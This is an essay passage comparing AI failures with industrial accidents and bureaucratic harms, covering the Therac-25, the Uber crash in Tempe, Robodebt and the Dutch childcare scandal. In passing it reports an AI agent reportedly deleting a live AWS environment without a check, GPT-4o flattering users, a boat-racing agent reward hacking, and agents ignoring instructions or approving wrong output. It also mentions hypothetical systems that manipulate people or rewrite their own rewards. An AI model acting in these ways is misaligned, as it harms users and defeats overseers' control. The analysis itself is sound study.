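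In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and she pressed the key to continue. The patient received an overdose and died from it five months later. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later it overdosed another man, who died within three weeks. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. They found that the overdose depended on how fast the operator edited the prescription.

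The cause was a bug in the program's check for edits. The machine took about eight seconds to set several magnets, and the program was supposed to keep checking throughout, but it cleared the flag that controlled the check after setting the first magnet. If the operator made a correction after that, one part of the program could move the turntable to the position for electrons while another kept the beam at its setting for X-rays.

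Leveson and Turner think it would be a mistake to blame the bug alone, because the Therac-20 contained it too. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug that killed people in Texas was only a nuisance there. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system in which software operates and that there will always be another bug. Another patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987, months after Hager's discovery. AECL eventually made extensive design changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. But looking back 30 years later in *The Therac-25*, Leveson notes that where engineers still use hardware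 backups, software often controls those too.

### Normal accidents

Leveson and Turner describe most accidents as system accidents, Charles Perrow's term. Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults and human errors combined to defeat the safety measures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he sorted technologies along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is how much parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily observe. *Tight coupling* is how far trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Bianchi and colleagues give an example of each combination.

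| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Most manufacturing | Rail transport |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants |

A university is complicated, but if a professor falls ill, someone else can take the class. On a railway, one stalled train quickly holds up the trains behind it, but everyone can see why. The staff of a nuclear plant may have to deal with trouble that spreads fast and that they don't understand.

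According to Perrow, this places conflicting demands on an organisation. Fast-spreading trouble calls for central authority, so that everyone acts at once and in the same way, while confusing trouble calls for people on the spot who know the equipment and can use their judgement. An organisation cannot fully provide both, so sooner or later it will have an accident. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the character of the system, not because they are common. A short commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, objects that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which produce an accident only when some event sets it off. This correction is fair, and it means that the theory can identify systems that are prone to accidents but doesn't predict what will go wrong in them or when.

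Bianchi and colleagues classed the AI of early 2023 as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled too, like nuclear plants. They give the example of children who ordered toys through Amazon's Alexa without their parents knowing, which was possible because the device had access to a credit card. For a car that takes spoken commands, they suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. AI agents have since moved toward tighter coupling, as they expected. In the AWS interruption, if the Financial Times's sources were right, an agent's decision took effect on a live service without any check. Amazon later introduced peer review, which adds a confirmation step like the one suggested for the car.

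Their evidence that AI is complex in Perrow's sense is more mixed. They cite the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, but having many parts doesn't by itself mean that the parts interact in surprising ways. Their machine translation example is stronger. Older systems translated in separate steps, and programmers could check for errors after each one. A modern system uses a single neural network for the whole task and has no such checkpoints. However, this also makes it hard to apply Perrow's theory to the inside of a model, because he was writing about pumps, valves and crews, each with a known function, and nobody can name the function of a single weight. His theory works better for the products and organisations that surround a model.

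The claim that an accident is "only a matter of time" also needs numbers. If a system has a chance p of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand. Williams and Yampolskiy report the reply to Perrow that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if it will probably happen long after the system has closed. This is reassuring about a single well-run plant but less so about AI, because of what Bianchi and colleagues call *availability*. Anyone with a computer can run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor. A thousand separate installations, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, would have a 63% chance of at least one accident in the first year. That calculation assumes the installations fail independently, which copies of one model do not. If they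 share a weakness, their accidents will tend to cluster.

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend examining the properties of the system around an AI component, such as how tightly it connects to other things and how much harm it could do, instead of looking for a root cause after a failure. They also warn that safety equipment can add to the confusion. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and a tool that explains an AI system's behaviour could similarly mislead operators when its explanation is wrong.

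They also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. The malice was human in six of those. In the other two, an AI system could arguably be seen as hostile: a game-playing program exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots fought over edits on behalf of their makers. The count supports treating most AI failures up to 2021 as accidents, and some researchers predict that even very capable systems will fail much as industrial plants do. But few AI systems in 2021 could act on their own for long, so the count is weak evidence about how AI agents fail.

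### Keeping a system within limits

Perrow's theory helps people identify which technologies to worry about, but Nancy Leveson's approach, *system safety*, is more useful to someone who has to run one. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Engineers begin by listing the *losses* they want to prevent, such as a death. They then look for *hazards*, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. They redesign the system so that it cannot enter those states, or add controls that bring it back to normal. On this view, an accident is a failure to keep the system within its safety constraints, whether or not a part has broken.

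For the Therac-25, the loss was an overdose, and the hazard was a full-strength beam with no filter. The constraint was that this must never happen. The Therac-20's circuits enforced that constraint regardless of what the software did. The Therac-25 relied on its software to enforce it, with no independent check.

This approach is attractive for AI because it doesn't depend on understanding a model's weights. A company can enforce a rule such as AWS's mandatory peer review without knowing why an agent might want to delete a live system. It works less well when the harm lies in what a model says. OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to flatter users into rash decisions, but a circuit breaker can't detect flattery, because any automatic check would need to make the same kind of judgement that the model was getting wrong.

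In "Unsafe at Any AUC", Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers mostly try to improve the component and neglect the system. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance, and the title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers who blamed crashes on reckless drivers. The paper lists six lessons that AI developers have not learned from earlier disasters. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they pass responsibility down to operators and users.

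After the US Navy introduced a special safety programme for its submarines, the only one it lost was the USS *Scorpion*, whose overhaul it had shortened by cutting safety-critical work. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly. The bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of its investments, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. In American healthcare, an AI model used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it.

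Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly. Many organisations rush and ignore bad news for years without a disaster, and the paper doesn't compare them with the ones that had disasters, so it can't show how much each habit raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" as such, arguing that risk arises when components interact in a real setting. That is a good reason to study the setting, but not to ignore the model, since some components are much more dangerous than others.

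### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system registered as the SUV approached at about 44 mph.

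| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
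| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system detected her early enough. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

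The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms were common and it wanted to avoid needless hard braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds just to reach the cap. Because the system could no longer avoid hitting the pedestrian, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

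The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that a standard model would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

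Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so nothing had broken in the ordinary sense. Leveson's account fits the crash better than Perrow's, because the hazard was obvious and the only control that could deal with it was a person's attention. The crash does resemble one of Perrow's system accidents, in that a tracking rule, a braking rule and a disabled safety feature combined to kill someone, but his accidents come from interactions that people didn't foresee. Uber knew that people cross roads in the wrong places. Its operators regularly encountered such pedestrians, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them.

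While the SUV was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television programme was streaming on her account throughout the drive. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or at least make the collision less severe.

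Uber had made such inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two people in each vehicle to one person doing both jobs, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Managers could check on operators with a camera inside the vehicle but seldom did unless someone reported a problem. These checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings, although she had driven the route 73 times.

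### Who took the blame

The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But it does name a "probable cause", here the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Kroll and colleagues report that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

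They see her as an example of what researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system, even if that person had little control over what happened. In her analysis of Air France flight 447, she notes that certification covered the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilots. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so only the pilots could have malfunctioned.

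The term fits the Tempe operator imperfectly. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road, and she was breaking a rule she had learned in training. A court could reasonably hold her responsible for that. But people are known to be bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber relied on her attention after removing the colleague who might have helped her keep it. The charge against her therefore covers one cause of the death and leaves out the choices that made her the last safeguard.

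AI companies use the same arrangement whenever they put a "human in the loop", someone who must approve or correct what a model produces. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous recommendation about medicines. The confirmation screen that Bianchi and colleagues propose could have the same effect. It loosens the coupling only if users read what they approve, and they may stop reading after approving many harmless actions.

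### Organisations that avoid accidents

Perrow's critics point out that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years without a major accident. Researchers call these *high-reliability organisations*, and the usual examples are the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, they put safety first, build in redundancy and train continuously, often in simulations. They also seem to avoid the conflict Perrow saw between central control and local decision-making, because their highly centralised goals and culture let people on the spot make decisions and still act consistently.

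Large internet companies offer a precedent closer to AI. Many of them use an *error budget*, which fixes in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service uses up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers commit themselves before they are under pressure to launch. But a company loses money when its service is down, whereas it may profit from a chatbot that harms some of its users. Kroll and colleagues expect that such companies would need outside pressure, such as regulation.

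It is also unclear whether AI developers could copy the Navy's methods. High-reliability organisations allow only limited trial and error, and their crews know their equipment thoroughly. AI companies release new models every few months and learn about many of the models' faults from customers.

Even a reliable organisation can decline. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. She called the underlying process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people accept a departure from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Something similar happened with the Therac-25, where staff could come to ignore warnings without ever deciding that this was safe. At one clinic the machine reported dose-rate malfunctions up to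 40 times a day, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to such messages.

Williams and Yampolskiy use this idea to reconcile Perrow with his critics. On their account, high-reliability research describes an organisation while its procedures still work. Over time, staff find quicker ways of doing things, and practice drifts away from the written rules. If an emergency then requires everyone to act together, they may no longer be able to, and the kind of accident Perrow described follows. A popular model compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese with shifting holes, where an accident happens when the holes line up by chance. A system that searched for gaps would not have to wait for chance.

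Kroll and colleagues apply the normalisation of deviance to AI and find that companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety and ship unfinished products as infrastructure. The AWS interruption could be another example. Engineers who have watched an agent make many harmless changes see less and less reason to ask for a second opinion. But this is a guess about AWS, and confirming it would require records of how often engineers skipped the approval before December 2025 and how often nothing went wrong when they did.

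*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, proposes that both schools start too late, because the important mistakes usually happen while contractors are designing the software, years before anyone uses it. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart, which an observer might easily have taken for wear. Specialists knew about the problem and had already written a fix, so the accident wasn't normal in Perrow's sense. They had given the problem low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the system for so long. The study argues that a better safety culture in the Army wouldn't have prevented the accident, because developers needed to know how soldiers used the system.

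The study recommends developing software in short cycles, with early feedback from users. This is good advice for designers of missile batteries, who may not meet a soldier until the design is nearly final. AI companies already use short cycles and early feedback, but these don't always prevent failures. User feedback probably helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

Calling accidents "normal" can also serve as an excuse. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations can shed responsibility by treating failures as inevitable and unpredictable. Perrow did not intend this. He thought people should redesign some dangerous technologies and abandon others. Bianchi and colleagues adopt his theory but say that abandoning AI "is not an option", which leaves only redesign. The people who choose a design are then responsible for it, and Uber had other designs to choose from. Within nine months of the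 crash, its engineers had changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and to brake in an emergency without delay. They had also solved the radar problem, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and Uber had put a second person back in the vehicle.

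## The view that AI systems fail as bureaucracies do

A bureaucracy can do a lot of harm without an accident, as in the case of the man on the boat who lost his pension. Some computer scientists and social scientists think that AI systems mostly fail this way. They trace these failures to what an organisation chose to count and what it left out. They propose better rules and an appeals process that works, and they blame the people who set the rules and those who ignored the complaints.

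### Files, categories and rules

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy is still the starting point, described an office that works from written files, sorts cases into categories and applies the rule for each category. He admired much about such offices. Their officials treat a cousin like anyone else, and Weber thought they outperform older forms of administration much as machines outperform handwork. But an official who considers only what is in the file will sometimes miss things that matter.

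Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI himself, applied this to AI in a 1987 talk, reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995). He argued that AI's techniques treat the mind as bureaucracy treats social life. He mainly meant *expert systems*, programs made of facts and if-then rules that engineers gathered by interviewing specialists. A doctor might ask a nurse whether a patient is eating. Before an examination, this means "Is she having a meal right now?" If the patient has anorexia, it may mean "Has she eaten enough today?", and after surgery, "Has she taken any food by mouth?" The nurse knows which question the doctor is asking. An expert system has one entry for "eating", and if the people who write its rules understand that entry differently, its conclusions become unpredictable. Engineers can give each meaning its own entry, but only if they think of it in advance.

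The comparison suited those systems well, because their makers tried to fix rigidity by adding rules, as bureaucracies do. One medical program had 6,500 rules about how symptoms relate to each other, and after fifteen years of work it reportedly got 75% of its carefully selected test cases right.

Winograd's explanation of why machines are rigid doesn't apply to today's language models, which don't consist of if-then rules and can usually tell from context what the doctor means. His point about responsibility still applies. The person who writes a rule can't take responsibility for its results in cases she couldn't foresee, and the person who applies it can't take responsibility for its wording, so in Winograd's phrase, "The result belongs to no one." Responsibility is even harder to assign for a trained model, because nobody wrote its weights.

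Richard Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) groups markets, bureaucracies and machines together. People invented all three to handle more information than one mind can, and all three do it by reducing reality to narrow inputs. A market reduces a house to a price, an office reduces a household to ticked boxes, and an image model reduces a cat to pixels. Each system then finds patterns in its inputs without determining their causes. The systems differ mainly in how they get information. Markets attract it with rewards, offices demand it, and machines scavenge or simulate it. People often complain that they can't understand these systems, but Danzig thinks they really object to not being understood by them.

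His claim that machines only find correlations was a judgement about the AI of the time, and his argument doesn't really depend on it. A system that understood causes perfectly would still fail a claimant if the form left out the deciding fact.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a related argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They see large models as a new way of organising what people have already written and recorded, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is misleading to treat them as developing individual minds. This view seems right for a chatbot that summarises medical advice, but it is less helpful for an agent that deletes a live environment, because libraries and price lists do not take actions of their own.

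A more hostile version comes from McQuillan, in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, who sees AI as bureaucracy intensified. His best evidence is a technical detail. A model that sorts things into categories usually computes a score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(z) over all categories.

A classifier's probabilities always add up to one across its categories, so it always picks one of them. If a model that only knows cats and dogs gives a photograph of a teapot scores of 1.2 for cat and 0.2 for dog, it will report a 73% probability of a cat. A form with no box for someone's situation creates a similar problem. Developers can add a "none of these" category, as an office can add an "other" box, or they can pass uncertain cases to a person.

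Heidelberg (2024), in *What's old is new*, goes further and proposes that AI perfects bureaucracy. He doubts that regulation can bring AI under meaningful human control, because AI perfects the very principle behind regulation. But Danzig notes that American law forces government agencies to be more open than they would otherwise be, which suggests that people can regulate systems made of rules, if imperfectly.

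### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the standard example of automated bureaucratic harm, involved hardly any AI. It began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which meant dividing a person's income for a longer period, typically a year, equally among the fortnights in that period.

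Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13, during which she claims a benefit. She earns A$26,000 in the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. To see what this does, take a simplified benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight, lets the recipient earn A$150 without losing anything, and falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. On averaged earnings, her entitlement would be

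600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$175 |
| False debt | None | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,525, although she received what she was due. Somebody who earned a steady A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same annual income, so nobody could tell the two apart from the annual figure alone. The narrow input that Danzig describes was a single income figure per year, used to assess what people were due each fortnight.

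By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The scheme ran until November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The department expected people to disprove what a computer had produced, as did the British Post Office, which prosecuted branch managers based on faulty accounting software.

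This failure did not require a bug, because the computer divided correctly. Engineers would say the fault was in the specification, which called for averaging income even though the law tied benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight. The Commission found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal ministers considered nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary.

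The New Daily (2023) reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, directly criticised the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had put the proposal forward as social services minister. She found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post with extracts from the report, notes damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which existed partly to catch such failures.

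Victims could appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme went on. Each decision settled only the case in front of the tribunal, so the department could cancel one debt and keep using averaging for everyone else.

### A learned suspicion in the Netherlands

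The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that the tax administration used from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Lacking Dutch nationality counted towards a higher score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told what had produced those scores, so it was hard to know what to look for and easy to assume that something must be wrong.

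Written rules and ordinary officials caused much of the remaining damage. The administration often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so a family that had received €10,000 and could not prove a contribution of €200 might owe all €10,000. Officials also pursued many parents, without using the model, because of suspicions about a childcare agency. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

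A model trained on an office's past decisions can also treat the office's habits as facts about the world. If two districts each have 1,000 families, and 2% of families in both make false claims, officials who check 500 families in the first district and 50 in the second will find about 10 false claims and 1. A model trained on these counts will treat living in the first district as a sign of fraud, officials will check even more families there, and the next data will seem to confirm the pattern. McQuillan describes a different Dutch system, SyRI, which searched government databases for people who resembled past fraudsters. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, so it could not have found fraud anywhere else.

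The two scandals need different remedies. An Australian tribunal could compare income averaging with the law and find it unlawful. A Dutch parent could contest the demand for repayment, but the suspicion that led to it came from a score whose reasons neither she nor the official could see.

### Decisions that nobody answers for

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies calls an arrangement like Robodebt an *accountability sink*, in which a decision has consequences but nobody can be made to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives an example from the book. A manager in a hotel company cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Months later, a guest arrives and her room isn't ready. The clerk can give her a voucher but not a room, and her complaint has no way to reach the manager.

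Davies thinks an accountability sink works by preventing the people a decision affects from influencing the system that made it. He also proposes a law that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. A clerk can't change the staffing, for example, so shouting at him is pointless. Nobody takes the blame in a sink, unlike in a moral crumple zone, where somebody with little control does.

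Sometimes nobody makes the decision. Davies's example is Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines, though no one there seems to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience, which led to the stories. The same could be said of a model trained to please users, like the flattering version of GPT-4o, except that identifiable people at OpenAI chose the reward signals and approved the release.

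Davies's law works better as a guide to repairing organisations than as a test of who deserves blame. Read literally, the law makes a manager less accountable if he arranges never to hear complaints, because he is then less able to correct his decisions. Most people would say he should answer for that arrangement.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make roughly this reply. They deny that AI inevitably creates what they call "ethics sinks". Where responsibility disappears, they argue, somebody designed the institution and the technology in a way that allowed it. For instance, a digital system doesn't automatically keep the records an inquiry would need, but an agency can insist on one that does. They fear that talk of inherently unaccountable AI could become self-fulfilling if governments believe it and stop asking for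 accountability.

They propose three conditions for using AI in a public office. Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings. Staff who work with an AI system must be able to check that it works correctly. The office must still be able to carry out the law and provide the long-term stability people expect from a civil service. Robodebt would have failed all three, since the people at the top avoided awkward questions, the notices went out faster than anyone could check them, and the scheme broke the law.

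The condition about checking is the hardest to satisfy. Anyone with a calculator and a payslip can check an averaged income. A caseworker who reviews a model's assessments can notice an absurd one, but not a tendency that appears only when an application contains some odd cue, like the fish dishes in the poisoned-recipe experiment. If the agency holds her responsible for the model's errors anyway, it closes the sink but makes her a crumple zone, blamed for errors she couldn't detect. Schmitz and Bryson's word "just" presumably rules this out, in which case some uses of AI will fail their test until checking improves.

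### Instructions with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied how to get one person to do what another wants, a problem that every office has. They call the person who gives the task the *principal* and the person who carries it out the *agent*. In practice, no principal can write a *complete contingent contract*, which would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a job, there are 2²⁰ possible situations, or just over a million.

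Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that AI developers have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward function serves as the contract, and it too leaves gaps. Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have parallels in AI. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

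| Why there is a gap | In a contract with a builder | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The builder finds an old well under the kitchen | The boat scores more by circling than by racing |
| Covering it would take too much work | The contract doesn't specify every screw | The developer doesn't score every kind of reply |
| Nobody can measure or prove it | A court can't easily tell whether he took care | No known method scores whether advice is wise |
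| The parties expect to settle it later | The owner will choose the tiles next month | The company will adjust the reward after release |

Incomplete human contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps. A contract for a farmer to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but everybody understands that a hurricane may excuse him and that he can't deliver rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can supply such implied terms. An engineer told to fix a problem in a cloud environment understands without a written rule that he shouldn't delete the environment while customers are using it. If the Financial Times's sources were right about AWS, Kiro either lacked that implied term or gave it too little weight.

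They also acknowledge an important difference between employees and AI systems. An employee has his own interests and needs a reason to put his employer's first, while an AI system's goal comes from its designers. But once training has begun with a flawed reward, the system pursues that reward, even against the designers' interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems *weakly strategic*. A *strongly strategic* system would do things like manipulate people or rewrite its own rewards.

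This comparison affects how far developers can be blamed for failures. If flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude, a developer can't fairly be blamed for failing to write a perfect reward. But a developer who knows there will be gaps can't use surprise as an excuse when one appears, just as a construction company can't claim that it didn't expect disputes with customers.

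### Organisations made of models

Some AI products are organised like offices. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents built on language models divide a task, perhaps with one as manager, one as programmer and one as tester. If AI fails as bureaucracies do, the similarity should be clearest in these systems.

Mert Cemri and colleagues examined this in 2025. They first had experts read 150 records of such systems at work and agree on a list of the ways they fail. They checked the list by measuring how often separate readers gave the same label, using a statistic called kappa:

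kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 0 means the readers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The study's value was 0.88. A language model then labeled many more records. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the final total as more than 1,600 records from seven systems, with 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

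*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how common the categories are and presents the shares as results from its own agents. Some of these shares are identical to figures Cemri's team had published, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples | What it would look like in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores explicit instructions (11.8%) | A clerk doesn't follow the brief |
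| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | An agent proceeds without clearing up an ambiguity (6.8%) or disregards another's input (1.9%) | A clerk guesses instead of telephoning the applicant |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent approves wrong output (9.1%) or stops too early (6.2%) | A supervisor signs without reading |

Cemri's team concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. Kroll and colleagues' point that safe components can form an unsafe system leads to the same conclusion.

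Other experiments have found agents behaving much like a committee. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had groups of agents estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

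The label "system design" also covers more than the design of the organisation. An agent that ignores explicit instructions may be in a badly designed team, or its model may be bad at following instructions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristic ways, which suggests that the models, the equivalent of a bureaucracy's staff, matter as well as the structure. It also found that language models acting as judges may disagree about the cause of a failure given the same information. Faulty runs often finish without an error message, so a judge has to work out from the text what went wrong.

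*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer list that focuses on communication and allows one failure to have several labels. This is sensible because a bad handover and a careless check often occur together. But the study covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. If agents also give in to the majority in conversations that end well, as committees surely do, then finding this behavior in failed conversations doesn't show that it caused the failures.

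### What officials can do and models cannot

Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it, but real officials can refuse, leak documents, resign or quietly find an exception. Schmitz and Bryson draw on research suggesting that bureaucracies depend on this, because officials with different moral outlooks together notice things the rules don't cover.

A rough calculation shows how variety among officials makes an objection more likely. Suppose that an unlawful instruction reaches 20 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Now suppose that one model does the work of all 20, and there is a 10% chance that its training left it disposed to object. Its copies will mostly object together or comply together, so the chance of any objection stays near 10%. Schmitz and Bryson think that even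 talk of identical copies gives the machines too much credit, because it counts them as colleagues. They worry more about governments losing people and the institutional memory those people hold, and about governments depending on a supplier that could go bankrupt or lose interest.

Officials also respond to penalties. The Robodebt commission recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. According to The New Daily, parts of the commission's report went to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and other bodies. The names remained secret, and a referral isn't a punishment, but the possibility of punishment gives other officials a reason to read legal advice. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that is more like rewriting an office manual than disciplining a clerk.

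However, officials do not reliably use their freedom. Robodebt ran for over four years even though the files contained legal advice against it. Officials are a safeguard that often fails, but replacing them with a model is still a loss unless another safeguard is added.

Written rules are also easier to challenge. A claimant's lawyer can read a rule, show that it conflicts with the law and have it struck down for everyone, but a model's weights contain no written rule to strike down. A model is easier to test, however. An auditor can give it the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's nationality, and count how often the answer changes. Nobody can do that with a human official, who would soon notice the repetition. If an agency gave outsiders this kind of access, bias in a model could be easier to prove than bias in an official.

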